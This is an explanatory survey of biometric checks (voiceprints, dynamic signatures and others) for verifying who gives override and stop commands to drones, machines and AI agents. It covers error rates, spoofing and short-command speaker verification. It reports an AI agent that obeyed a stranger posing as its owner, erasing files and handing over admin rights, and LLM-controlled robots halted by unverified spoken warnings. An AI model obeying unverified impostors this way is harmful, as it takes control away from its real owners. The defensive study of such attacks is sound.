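# Biometric authentication of override commands: voiceprints, dynamic signatures and resistance to spoofing

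## Override commands and how a biometric check works

An override command is an instruction that stops a running system, changes its course or replaces its decision, and that only certain people may give. The system may be a drone, a production machine or a software agent with access to its owner's accounts. It must verify that an authorised person gave the command. Passwords and key cards can serve this purpose, but both can pass to someone else. Biometric authentication instead compares a measurement of a person's body or behaviour with a stored reference from the same person. Voice and handwriting suit commands well because giving the order produces the measurement. An operator supplies a voice sample by speaking an order, or a dynamic signature by signing one on a tablet. A dynamic signature records the pen's position, pressure and speed over time rather than a finished image.

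*A Multi-tasking Model of Speaker-Keyword Classification for Keeping Human in the Loop* (Li, Parsan and colleagues, 2022) describes voice control for a semi-autonomous bridge-inspection drone that flies a pre-planned route while an inspector supervises. The inspector says a wake-up word and then a short command. "Hover" holds the drone still, "Backward" sends it back along its path, "Task" with a number starts a new job, and "Stop" ends the current job and lets the inspector take control. The drone should respond to authorised inspectors but not to other workers on the site. Eight trainee inspectors recorded each word about fifty times; five represented authorised inspectors and three represented outsiders. The system refused 33 of 543 commands from the authorised group and accepted 78 of 326 from the outsiders.

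Suppose the drone's microphone now picks up the word "Stop". Whether the drone should act on it depends on four separate questions:

- **Authentication:** who gave the command?
- **Authorisation:** may that person give it?
- **Integrity:** did it arrive unaltered?
- **Freshness:** did the person give it now?

A biometric comparison directly addresses only authentication. Authorisation depends on lists and roles. After an inspector retires, the model of Li and colleagues can still recognise the voice, but the drone should no longer respond to it. Integrity can fail without any attacker. For the inspector whose speech gave the most trouble, the system identified the keyword correctly 95.3% of the time, so it mistook roughly one genuine command in twenty for a different word. Freshness can fail because a recording of the inspector saying "Stop" on Monday still has the inspector's voice when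 someone replays it on Thursday. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the login guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual remedy, a challenge or one-time value that exposes a replayed message. A spoken word on its own contains neither, and a biometric check used alone leaves both integrity and freshness unsolved.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt running systems, describes an AI agent that obeyed a stranger who had adopted its owner's display name. On his orders, the agent erased its files, gave him its administrative privileges and switched itself off. The rule that an owner may give such orders was sound, but the agent had no reliable way to tell who its owner was.

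### Stop commands and other overrides

A stop command is an override command that only halts the system or puts it in a safe state. Other overrides redirect the system: they give it a new task, reverse a decision or transfer control. A command's name does not reliably show which kind it is. Among the drone's commands, "Hover" comes closest to a pure stop command, whereas "Stop" also abandons the job and changes who is flying. The agent in Perez's case received both kinds in one exchange, a stop command to shut down and a redirecting command to hand over administrative privileges.

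European law also distinguishes overriding a system from stopping it. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced in the July 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A separate point requires that they be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. In the United States, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical capability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down. It also lists milder measures for regulators to consider, such as throttling a service or moving dependent operations to a backup. Neither text has a rule on how to verify the person who gives the order. This is less surprising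 given that Perez found binding stop requirements of any kind in only seven of forty AI governance instruments.

A stop command does not necessarily need a biometric check. The law intentionally allows anyone to press the red stop button beside an escalator. But even there, a needless stop can injure riders, and in a chemical plant an abrupt shutdown can cause the very release it was meant to prevent. How strict the check should be depends on the harm that a wrong acceptance or a wrong refusal would cause, which differs between stopping a system and redirecting it.

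### From enrolment to decision

A biometric check begins with enrolment, well before any command. The operator provides several samples under supervision, ideally in conditions like those of later use. Software converts each sample into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that captures what is characteristic of the person and as little else as possible. A common method then averages these embeddings into one stored reference, the template. A voice template is usually called a voiceprint.

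When someone later gives a command and claims to be that operator, the software converts the new sample in the same way and compares the result with the template. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes this as a two-stage arrangement in which a front end produces the embeddings and a back end computes how similar they are. One popular measure is the cosine similarity. If *t* is the template and *x* the embedding of the new sample, the score is

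*s* = (*t* · *x*) / (|*t*| |*x*|),

which reaches 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system then compares *s* with a threshold, a number that somebody chose in advance. A score at or above the threshold leads to acceptance, a lower one to refusal. Dynamic signatures need different measurements and often a different formula for the score, but the sequence from enrolment to decision is the same.

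Even a genuine user almost never gets a perfect score, because people do not say a word or write their name the same way twice, and microphones and tablets add noise. The check therefore establishes only that a sample was similar enough, by a standard the system's owner set, and never proves identity outright.

All this describes verification, which checks one claimed identity against one template. The drone's inspectors do not announce who they are, so its software finds the group member the speaker most resembles and accepts the command if that member scores far enough ahead of the runner-up. Searching a group tends to give an impostor more chances. If a system compares a stranger with 30 templates, and each comparison independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong match, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. Blending everyone into one group template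 does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues tried that with 30 speakers, and it separated insiders from outsiders worse than chance.

### The threshold and its two errors

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons with another person's ordinary sample that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons with the right person's sample that it wrongly refuses. NIST takes the first term from the standard biometric vocabulary of ISO/IEC (2022), the international standards bodies. Both rates depend on the threshold, as a small invented example makes clear. An operator gives ten commands, and ten other people each say the same command in their own voice while claiming to be the operator. The scores, in descending order, are these:

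| Speaker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Other people | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The two rows overlap. The operator's worst attempt, perhaps with a cold or in high wind, scored lower than four of the impostors. No threshold can therefore sort all twenty correctly, and moving it only exchanges one kind of error for the other:

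| Threshold | Operator refused | FNMR | Others accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 0.62 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

At 0.62 the two rates are both 20%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it reduces a whole system to one figure, which makes two systems easy to compare. It is not a recommended setting, and there is little reason to operate a system at that point when one error is much worse than the other.

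The drone data show the same trade-off. The software's threshold was about 7.0, on a scale that measures how far the best candidate leads the runner-up. At that threshold, the software accepted 36% of commands from the most successful outsider and refused 11% from the authorised inspector with the worst record. The published score distributions imply that a threshold of about 14.8 would have kept the outsider's acceptance rate below 25%, but the software would then have refused about a quarter of the inspector's commands.

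NIST notes that designers usually set the threshold to keep the FMR low, since a refused user can often try again or log in another way. Its rules for government login require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group and recommend an FNMR below 5%. If a tester runs *n* independent impostor comparisons and sees no false match, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*, so showing that a system meets the FMR requirement takes some 30,000 comparisons even with no false matches. The drone study's 24% acceptance rate is good evidence that this particular check was weak, but it is not a precise estimate for strangers in general, because it comes from 326 impostor utterances by three people.

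### Impostors who make no effort, and attackers who do

The "other people" in the table claimed a false identity but spoke normally, without trying to sound like the operator. Testers call them zero-effort impostors. The FMR counts only their attempts, and NIST states that its limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to them.

A presentation attack, also called spoofing, is an imitation or recording that someone presents to the sensor to pass as another person. Examples include a recorded voice played through a loudspeaker and a practised forgery on a signature tablet. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false data into the system behind the sensor, bypassing the microphone or tablet.

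A low FMR gives no information about either. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.70 brought the FMR down to zero, but about seven in ten clean recordings of the operator's voice would still pass, because they *are* the operator's voice and produce scores like those in the top row. A perfect copy gets through as often as the genuine person does, at a rate of 1 − FNMR, so raising the threshold rejects perfect copies only as often as it rejects the operator. Poorer copies score somewhere between the top and bottom rows, and only a test with actual attacks can establish where.

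For that reason testers report a separate figure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which is the share of presentation attacks of a given kind that the whole system accepts. The system includes any presentation attack detection (PAD), a component that determines whether a sample comes from a live person or from an imitation or recording. NIST recommends an IAPAR below 0.07. A system could meet both this recommendation and the FMR limit and still accept a presentation attack several hundred times as often as an ordinary stranger. Injection needs different protection because both rates assume that the sample came from the sensor. NIST sets no acceptance rate for injection, but recommends that the verifying system establish the integrity of the sensor and the device around it.

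None of the nine experiments by Li and colleagues included a spoofed command. The 78 wrongly accepted utterances all came from people speaking in their own voices.

### Borrowed evidence

Little published work tests biometrics on override commands for AI systems. The drone study comes close, but it had eight speakers and tested no attacks. A more recent paper, *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), tested an AI system but took no biometric measurements. It simulated a household robot with a language model choosing its actions, and found that short spoken safety warnings from an unverified source could often halt the robot. When the model was instructed to act only on registered voices, the most effective warnings still stopped the robot in 58% of trials on average across four models, compared with 68% without any defence. The instruction was unlikely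 to work well because the model received a text transcript, which doesn't preserve the speaker's voice.

In another variant, the transcript labelled the operator as verified and the intruder as unknown, as a voice check placed before the model might. Only one of the four models became clearly less likely to stop. This suggests that a failed check has to block the command before it reaches the model, because a model may still act on a command labelled as unverified. Steinberg and Gal recommend voiceprint verification at the point where speech is converted to text, but leave testing it to future work.

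Most of the measurements therefore come from other settings. Banks and call centres use voice to authenticate customers, though Security Journal Americas' *Is voice biometrics ready for its mic drop?* describes even that use as limited. For consumer voice assistants, *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) presents a body-worn device that lets an assistant execute only its owner's commands. The device had a false positive rate below 0.1% in a test with 18 users and 30 commands. In industry, Fraunhofer IDMT's *Speaker recognition* describes machines that only authorised workers can operate by voice and that can enrol a new operator in seconds. The remaining evidence comes from government login and from laboratory benchmarks, where researchers run competing systems on the same recordings.

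These settings differ from an override in ways that affect the numbers. A bank can ask a caller for another sentence, whereas each command in the drone study fitted into a 1.5-second clip. An operator in an emergency may be shouting over machinery. NIST's rules for government logins forbid voice comparison and permit other biometrics only with a physical authenticator, such as a security key. The error limits in those rules are a useful yardstick for a voice check, but a voice check that met them would still be forbidden.

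## Biometric signals available for checking an operator

An organisation that wants to check who is giving a command can choose from several biometric signals. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid voice comparison but allow fingerprint, face and iris. *Comprehensive Survey* (Alrawili, AlQahtani and Khan, 2023) divides such signals into physiological traits, which come from the form of the body, and behavioural traits, which come from how a person does something. Fingerprint, face and iris are physiological, while typing rhythm and dynamic signatures are behavioural. A voice depends partly on the anatomy of the throat and mouth, but a microphone can measure it only while someone is speaking, and people speak differently from one day to the next, so it makes sense to treat voice as behavioural when checking commands.

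The table compares six signals on five points, the first being whether the user gives the signal deliberately. NIST calls this authentication intent and requires the user to respond explicitly to each request, which makes it harder for someone else to use the check without the user's knowledge. The entries on how outsiders can capture a face, fingerprint or iris also come from NIST. Most of the other entries are judgements based on what each sensor has to measure.

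| Signal | Deliberate act? | Works at a distance or with busy hands? | Can others record it in ordinary life? | Replaceable after copying? | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Usually, though the microphone also picks up speech meant for other people | Both, within microphone range | Easily, from a conversation or call | No, only the phrase can change | Microphone |
| Dynamic signature | Yes | Neither | The finished image often, the movement rarely | Partly, by practising a new one | Tablet or touchscreen, often with a stylus |
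| Fingerprint | Usually | Neither; needs a bare finger | Yes, from objects the person touched | Only by using another finger | Fingerprint reader |
| Face | Not necessarily | Both, within camera view | Easily, with a photograph | No | Camera |
| Iris | Partly; the person must look towards the camera | Busy hands yes, distance only with good optics | With a high-resolution camera | Only by using the other eye | Specialised or high-resolution camera |
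| Typing rhythm | Typing is, giving the rhythm is not | Neither | Mainly with software on the person's device | Hardly | Keyboard and software |

Face recognition needs no action from the operator, which helps when the operator's hands are busy but is also its main weakness for authenticating a command. A phone's front camera may capture its owner's face while the owner is doing something unrelated, so NIST requires a separate action in such cases, like tapping a button. On a control console, the button would then issue the command and the camera would establish only that the operator was nearby. A colleague could press the button while the operator's face was in view.

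### Command and identity in one act

Speech can close this gap, because a spoken order also supplies the voice sample. This helps only if the system checks the same sound that it acts on. Hernández Acosta, Reinhardt and colleagues point out in *Beyond Wake Words* (2024) that many smart speakers authenticate users mainly on the wake word, so a second person can interject a different command after the owner has said the wake word. Their prototype compares the whole command with the owner's voice profile. It recognised legitimate users with 93% precision and 95% recall, meaning 7% of the samples it attributed to them came from someone else and it missed 5% of their own. In a study with 17 participants, precision fell as the group of users grew.

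The movement of a signature identifies the signer, but people normally sign a name, so the command is in the text on the screen. Software has to link the signature to that text, or somebody could attach a genuine signature to another order. An operator could instead write the command word by hand, and the handwriting would then both identify the operator and give the command, as speech does.

The way an operator enters a command can also help identify them. Typing has a rhythm, but "halt" offers very little to compare, with only four keystrokes and three gaps between them. *Continuous Authentication of UAV Flight Command Data* proposes recognising a drone pilot from the sequence of commands sent with the levers of an ordinary radio transmitter. It assumes that every pilot has a distinctive pattern. This could help detect a hijacking in mid-flight, but a single stop command is too short to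 show a pattern.

Behaviour also varies more than anatomy, and the variation is harder to average out in very short samples. In *Evaluation of Resemblyzer Ability to Authenticate the Person by Short Audio Records* (2025), Trusov, Turuta and Uzlov recorded one man saying seventeen one-word drone commands on a standard computer microphone and compared each recording with the others. Only 30% of the comparisons reached a similarity of 0.8, which they counted as a clear match. "Stop", which lasted about one second, reached the more lenient threshold of 0.75 against seven of the other sixteen words. Much of this variation probably comes from the words themselves, so comparing "Stop" with an earlier "Stop" should work better. Clips became reliable at about 2.6 seconds, but reaching that length required extra words before the command.

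### Why nobody can reset a voice

NIST's guidelines state that biometric characteristics are not secrets, since others can often obtain them online or without consent. Alrawili and colleagues, by contrast, describe duplicating a trait as nearly impossible, and they list the fact that nobody can physically steal one as a strength of biometrics. NIST's position is stronger because, although a thief cannot take a voice away from its owner, an attacker needs only a copy, and the owner may never notice that one exists.

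A stolen password is a smaller problem than a stolen voice recording because a password is arbitrary, so the owner can replace it and make the stolen copy useless. Enrolling a voice again produces a voiceprint close to the old one, because both come from the same throat and speaking habits. A recording that scored 0.9 against the old voiceprint will probably score about as high against the new one.

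Template protection partly addresses the problem of stolen biometric templates. In one form, the system stores a scrambled version *f*(*t*, *k*) of the template *t*, where *k* is a replaceable key. It scrambles each new sample *x* with the same key and compares *f*(*x*, *k*) with the stored version. The scrambling has to preserve similarity so that two samples from the same person still get a high match score. If someone steals the stored version, the system's owner chooses a new key *k*′ and enrols the operator again, and the stolen data should no longer match.

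Scrambling a voiceprint with a replaceable key protects against theft from the database, but not against a recording of the operator played into the microphone, because the system scrambles the recording with the new key just as it would live speech. NIST adds that few such schemes are available.

Someone whose fingerprint has been copied could switch to another finger, and someone whose iris has been copied could use the other eye, but nobody has a spare face or voice. A signature is easier to replace because its owner can practise a new one, although the new one would probably vary more at first. An operator whose voice has been recorded can change the phrase so that the old recording fails. The new phrase then works as a spoken password, but it offers little protection against someone who can generate new speech in the operator's voice.

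### Documented uses and proposals

The deployed systems are mostly smart speakers, and their voice checks are limited. Google's Voice Match compares a speaker with the voices that users have linked to the device before it gives personal results. If nobody matches, the device treats the request as a guest's and withholds only those results. On a more recent page, Google describes the feature as a way to tell users apart and personalise responses. According to GearBrain, Google admits that a recording of a user's voice could give access to personal information.

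Some products require a PIN for riskier commands. Amazon's Alexa could lock doors by voice before it could unlock them, and Consumer Reports explains that users must speak a PIN every time they unlock one. *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands* describes the same arrangement for security-sensitive commands. In the wrong hands, unlocking a door does more harm than locking it, just as redirecting a system does more harm than stopping it, and the extra check applies to the more harmful action. Other people can overhear the PIN, but its owner can change it.

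The most detailed design for vehicles is patented, but it may not be in use on any aircraft. *Systems and methods for secure commands in vehicles* (Schwindt and Foye, 2021) describes a system for GE Aviation that makes a new voiceprint for each flight. It can take the sample from the pilot's radio conversation with air traffic control while the aircraft taxis from the gate to the runway. Before accepting the sample, it uses flight data to check that the aircraft is in a secure state, and it can also check that the sound came from an authorised place in the cockpit. A handover command from the enrolled pilot allows a change of configuration, presumably to admit another pilot's voice. The system can delete the voiceprint after landing, which protects the pilot's privacy and makes a stolen template less useful, but a good recording of the same pilot could still match the voiceprint for the next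 flight.

The design also keeps separate lists of permitted commands for different people and sources. For example, air traffic control might be able to change the aircraft's radio frequency remotely, while other commands would work only from on board. These lists handle authorisation, which *Voice Agents* (2026) likewise separates from recognising a voice.

Under one claim in the patent, a verified voice outside the cockpit could override the lock even if someone inside had set the door to stay locked. That would help a captain whom a colleague had shut out. It would also make the door only as secure as the voice check, since a hijacker with a copy of the captain's voice could open it too. Schwindt and Foye suggest detecting stress in the voice as a further safeguard, but a captain locked out of the cockpit would presumably be under stress too.

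Al Majalla reports that armed forces already use voiceprints to ensure that only designated controllers can give spoken instructions to AI-operated technology, but it names no system or source. A system that accepts voice commands does not necessarily verify the speaker. In October 2026, the Russian development centre Ushkuynik presented software that directs groups of drones by voice or text. The software checks whether the drones can carry out the task and waits for the operator to confirm the start. Mironov (2026), in a report for Vesti, mentions no check on who is speaking.

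Proposals to authenticate drone operators by voice go back at least to Konakhovych (2018), who combined voice authentication with protected radio transmission of spoken commands. The security review *SoK* (2025) lists speaker authentication among the defences for humanoid robots' voice interfaces, but the work it describes under that heading blocks inaudible ultrasonic commands and does not identify speakers.

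*SAUCF* (Shah, Aggarwal and Saraswat, 2025) describes field trials of a prototype farm drone system that checks the operator's voice and face and uses a language model to turn spoken requests into flight plans. The checks accepted eight of ten enrolled users and none of ten outsiders. With so few outsiders tested, the true rate of accepting outsiders could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Background speech and bystanders in the camera's view, both common on working farms, contributed to the wrong refusals.

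The two checks together took about 32 seconds. That is tolerable before a survey flight, but a drone moving at 10 metres per second would travel more than 300 metres in that time. For emergencies, Shah and colleagues keep a manual override on the ordinary radio controller, so the operator can intervene immediately.

None of these systems uses a dynamic signature. A signature would suit slower overrides, such as a supervisor's approval to restart a machine or a doctor's decision to reverse an automated treatment plan, because the person has time to read the order on a screen and sign it. It would not suit an emergency shutdown, where finding the stylus could take longer than the operator has.

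### Protective clothing and public voices

An operator who has to redirect an industrial robot may be wearing protective gloves and a mask. The gloves cover the fingerprints and the mask hides much of the face. An iris camera might still work, unless the operator also wears goggles that reflect the light or has to keep watching the robot. A gloved hand can hold a stylus, but thick gloves change the grip and therefore the movement that a signature check measures. They also disturb typing.

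Voice is the best of the six signals here because it needs neither free hands nor a clear view of the face. The mask still muffles it and the machinery adds noise, so enrolling operators with their masks on would help. An operator who only wants to stop the robot can press a large button, even while wearing gloves. NIST requires that users always have a non-biometric alternative, even for ordinary logins.

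The choice changes if the authorised person is a head of government whose voice is on thousands of recordings. Those recordings almost certainly include the word "stop", so simply replaying it might defeat a one-word voice check. If the system picks a longer phrase at random, an attacker is less likely to find it in the recordings, but can still use them to produce a convincing synthetic voice more easily. Photographs of the face are just as plentiful, and some may be sharp enough to show the iris. Published documents may show the signature, but not the pen movements that produced it. Copying a fingerprint usually requires an object that the person touched. A dynamic signature or fingerprint is therefore the better choice for this person, preferably together with a physical key.

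Any colleague with a phone can record an ordinary inspector saying "Stop", so the inspector's position differs less from the head of government's than it may seem. Fame mainly means that more people already have recordings and can attempt an attack from anywhere in the world. If a well-known person also has to give commands in gloves and a mask, the signals that still work are largely the ones strangers can copy most easily. That person needs a physical key that works with gloves on, whichever biometric accompanies it.

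## Verifying a speaker from a spoken command

To check who said "Stop", software has to reduce about a second of sound to numbers that it can compare with a voiceprint. It starts by making a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual method. The software samples the sound 16,000 times a second, takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, and computes the energy in 80 frequency bands for each window. One second of speech becomes a grid about 100 columns wide and 80 rows high.

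A longer recording gives a wider grid, but the comparison needs lists of equal length. A neural network gets around this by computing a set of features *h*ₖ for each moment *k* and then pooling them over time. Kang, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Short Segments*, describe a common form of pooling, which takes a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation:

μ = Σ αₖ*h*ₖ  and  σ = √(Σ αₖ*h*ₖ² − μ²).

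The weights αₖ add up to 1, and the network sets them so that informative moments count for more. A mean has the same number of entries whether the speech lasts one second or sixty. Further layers compress the result into the embedding, which has 192 numbers in Kang and colleagues' system and in *Manifold-Constrained Residual Adaptation with Frame-Adaptive Layer Aggregation for Speaker Verification* (2026). Resemblyzer, the small open-source library that Trusov and colleagues tried on drone commands, produces embeddings of 256 numbers.

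Engineers train such a network to identify the speaker in each of a huge number of clips, with a penalty that pushes different people's embeddings apart. One public training set, VoxBlink2, has 111,284 speakers. The operator doesn't need to be among them, because a network that has learned to separate so many voices can usually separate new ones too. A few enrolment recordings are then enough to make the operator's voiceprint.

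### Cosine scores and calibration

The usual score is the cosine similarity introduced earlier, *s* = (*t* · *x*) / (|*t*| |*x*|). Here *t* · *x* is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and each list's length, |*t*| or |*x*|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a voiceprint has only three numbers. The operator's is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a new command gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). The top of the fraction is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Each list has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the score is 0.96. A second command gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Only the middle numbers contribute, so the score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Trusov and colleagues put typical scores at 0.8 to 0.95 for the same speaker and 0.3 to 0.6 for different speakers, and mention 0.75 as a common default threshold. At that threshold, the first command would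 pass and the second would fail.

A score of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance that the operator spoke, and the same score can be strong evidence on one microphone and weak evidence on another. Calibration deals with this by converting the score, often with a straight line:

ℓ = *a* × *s* + *b*.

Engineers choose *a* and *b* using recordings of known speakers, so that ℓ approximates the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the score is if the operator spoke than if someone else did. An ℓ of 4.6 corresponds to a ratio of about 100. A threshold on ℓ can then keep its meaning when the equipment changes.

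Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*, fitted a separate line for each combination of telephone and video recordings, which lowered the EER of one of their systems from 8.6% to 7.8%. A popular alternative, which rescales each score by how closely the two recordings resemble those of many strangers, made the errors worse, probably in part because the researchers had too few strangers recorded under matching conditions. An organisation that takes commands over its own radios would therefore need labelled recordings made over those radios.

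### A fixed phrase or any words

Text-dependent systems require the speaker to say a particular phrase and check both the voice and the words, while text-independent systems accept any words and check only the voice. A fixed phrase makes the comparison easier because the enrolment samples and the new sample contain the same sounds in the same order, so more of the difference between them comes from the speaker.

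Zeinali, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Text-dependent Speaker Verification Challenge 2024*, describe a competition that used five Persian and five English phrases. Each enrolment consisted of three recordings of one phrase, and a system had to accept only the enrolled speaker saying the enrolled phrase. The best three of eight teams had EERs between 1.0% and 1.2%, while three others were above 17%. Rostami and Jafarzadeh (2026), in *Text-Dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024*, reached an EER of 1.3%, largely by adapting networks trained on speech not limited to set phrases, so a developer can start from an existing network.

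The leading system was also good at rejecting the right person saying the wrong phrase, with an EER of 0.23% for that error alone. This matters for commands, since a recording of the operator saying "Hover" should not pass as "Stop". In a second task, where the users' phrases were new to the developers, the winner had an EER of 1.0%, the next team 2.4% and the last 17.5%.

A stop command suits the fixed-phrase approach well because there are few such commands, they are known in advance, and the operator can enrol each one. The shortest of the competition's English phrases, "OK Google", had the lowest error rate, which Zeinali and colleagues attribute to its familiarity. But it has four syllables, while "Stop" has one. A redirecting command such as "Land beside the north gate" has too many variants to enrol, so it needs a check that accepts any words. That comparison is harder, but the command's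 greater length partly makes up for it.

In an emergency, a strict fixed-phrase system would reject the command of an authorized operator who shouted "No, no, stop it!" instead of the enrolled phrase. Enrolling several likely wordings would help, though each additional one would give an impostor another template to match.

### Why one second is rarely enough

"Stop" contains a single vowel and a few consonants, so the network has little speech to average, and what it has depends heavily on the word. Trusov and colleagues also recorded a woman, and 68% of the comparisons between her one-word commands reached 0.8, compared with 30% for the man whose commands often failed to match each other. No score exceeded 0.72 when they compared the man's words with the woman's. But when they compared each person's short words with 13 to 16 seconds of the same person reading aloud, which is closer to a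 normal enrolment, none of the 34 words reached 0.8. Nine scored below 0.6, as did many of the comparisons between the man and the woman.

The man then put "Ginger, listen to me" before each command, and 16 of the 17 longer clips now reached 0.8 when compared with his long reading. The reading did not contain the added words, so the improvement cannot come merely from repeating them. The evidence for the study's figure of 2.6 seconds for reliable results is limited, because that is the length of the shortest clip in this last set and the researchers tested nothing between 1.8 and 2.6 seconds. They also compared no other speaker's clips of that length with the man's voiceprint, so the results show that one man's voice became easier to recognise, but not how often somebody else would have passed.

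Larger tests support the general conclusion. Kang and colleagues used VoxCeleb1, a standard collection of speech from online videos, and cut the clips to different lengths. They compared a conventional system with one that they had designed and trained for one-second clips:

| Length of speech | EER, conventional system | EER, system for short clips |
|---|---|---|
| Full clip | 1.0% | not reported |
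| 3 seconds | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| 2 seconds | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 second | 18.4% | 8.3% |

Most of the improvement at one second came from training on short clips, which alone lowered the conventional design's EER to 10.3%. The specialised system's improvement at one second comes with more errors at three seconds. On a harder list of comparisons, its EER at one second was 14.6%.

Jung and colleagues at Samsung got better results on the same collection. With five seconds of enrolment speech and a one-second test, the systems they trained from scratch had EERs of 3.3% to 4.8%. They trained their conventional systems on two-second clips, while Kang and colleagues used clips of three and six seconds, which probably explains part of the difference. Even the lowest of these error rates is about three times the rate for full clips. Kang and colleagues note that commands to voice-activated devices typically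 last less than two seconds.

Longer commands therefore make the check more reliable, but they take time. "Ginger, listen to me, Stop" lasted 1.8 seconds longer than "Stop".

### Checking more than the wake word

A system can verify the speaker from the wake word, a fixed phrase that users say often and can enrol carefully. But if it checks only the wake word, anyone can give the command that follows. An attacker needs only a recording of the owner saying "Alexa" and can then speak the command themselves.

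Hernández Acosta and colleagues tested their whole-command check against this attack by joining one person's wake phrase to another person's command. The check wrongly accepted 0.43% of attempts with native English speakers. It took about a fifth of a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so speed is not a reason to leave the command unchecked. However, these commands came from a long passage read in a laboratory. With real commands of two to four seconds and simulated households of five, 31% of the samples that the system attributed to a user came from somebody else.

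Checking the whole recording does not completely solve the problem either. In "Ginger, listen to me, Stop", the introduction makes up almost two-thirds of the speech. If the system makes one embedding from the whole clip, the operator's voice in the introduction could raise the score above the threshold even when a bystander says "Stop". Scoring the last word separately would again leave the system with a one-second sample. A better option is to lengthen the command itself, as in "Stop inspection drone two", so that the same words identify the speaker and give the instruction. None of this stops a recording of the complete command or a cloned voice saying it, as Hernández Acosta and colleagues acknowledge.

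### Error rates against ordinary impostors

The 1% error rates come from tests in which the new recordings resemble the training data. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) reports that one publicly available model had an EER of 0.76% on VoxCeleb1 but 8.06% on NIST's 2024 test. The NIST test used telephone calls and video soundtracks in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. The enrolment and test recordings could differ in both source and language, and the test recordings lasted about 5 to 60 seconds.

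Combining several systems helped Cumani and colleagues, from the same team, reach 6.7% when they could train only on the organisers' data and 4.5% when they could add other public data. Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* that some systems did better with three enrolment recordings of 10 seconds than with three of 60 seconds. For an override over a radio link, the NIST results are a more realistic starting point than the VoxCeleb ones, but they are probably still optimistic, since even the shortest NIST test recordings were several times as long as "Stop".

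An EER of 1% also falls well short of the FMR that NIST requires for government logins. At that threshold one ordinary impostor in 100 gets through, against a limit of 1 in 10,000. The system's owner can raise the threshold, but the EER does not show how many genuine commands the system would then refuse. The fixed-phrase competition gives a little more information, because its organisers also measured a weighted cost. They counted a wrong refusal as ten times as costly as a wrong acceptance and assumed that 1% of attempts were genuine. After rescaling, the cost is

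FNMR + 9.9 × FMR.

Against impostors saying the right phrase, the leading system's lowest cost was 0.0316. Neither term can be larger than the total, so at that threshold the FNMR was at most 3.2% and the FMR at most 0.32%. The FNMR is within NIST's recommended 5%. The bound on the FMR is 32 times NIST's limit, though the actual rate may be lower, so the result does not show that one of the best current systems could satisfy both conditions, even with a phrase the user had enrolled.

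### When the voice or the equipment changes

A system wrongly refuses speakers more often when their command sounds different from their enrolment samples. Hernández Acosta and colleagues added traffic and rain noise to clean recordings, and simulated speech through a closed door by removing the higher frequencies. *Beyond EER* (2026) covers a change of equipment by comparing four systems on the same test with speech sampled 16,000 and 8,000 times a second. The lower rate, used in ordinary telephony, keeps no sound above 4,000 hertz.

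*Improved Vocal Effort Transfer Vector Estimation for Vocal Effort-Robust Speaker Verification* (López-Espejo, Prieto and colleagues, 2023) compared normal speech with shouting by 22 Finnish speakers and with whispering by 36 English speakers. The system it tested had the same two main components as the conventional system used by Kang and colleagues (2026), so the results are not obsolete. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared neutral speech with acted fear. The table shows how much each change raised the errors.

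| Change since enrolment | Measure | Without change | With change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic noise | Genuine commands refused | 5% | 37% | Hernández Acosta and colleagues |
| Rain noise | Genuine commands refused | 5% | 41% | Hernández Acosta and colleagues |
| Muffled speech | Genuine commands refused | 5% | 68% | Hernández Acosta and colleagues |
| Telephone sampling rate | EER, four systems | 2.6–4.8% | 6.1–29.7% | *Beyond EER* |
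| Shouting | EER | 7.3% | 21.8% | López-Espejo and colleagues |
| Whispering | EER | 0.6% | 9.8% | López-Espejo and colleagues |
| Acted fear | EER, mean of 12 models | 8.3% | 25.6% | Kamel and colleagues |

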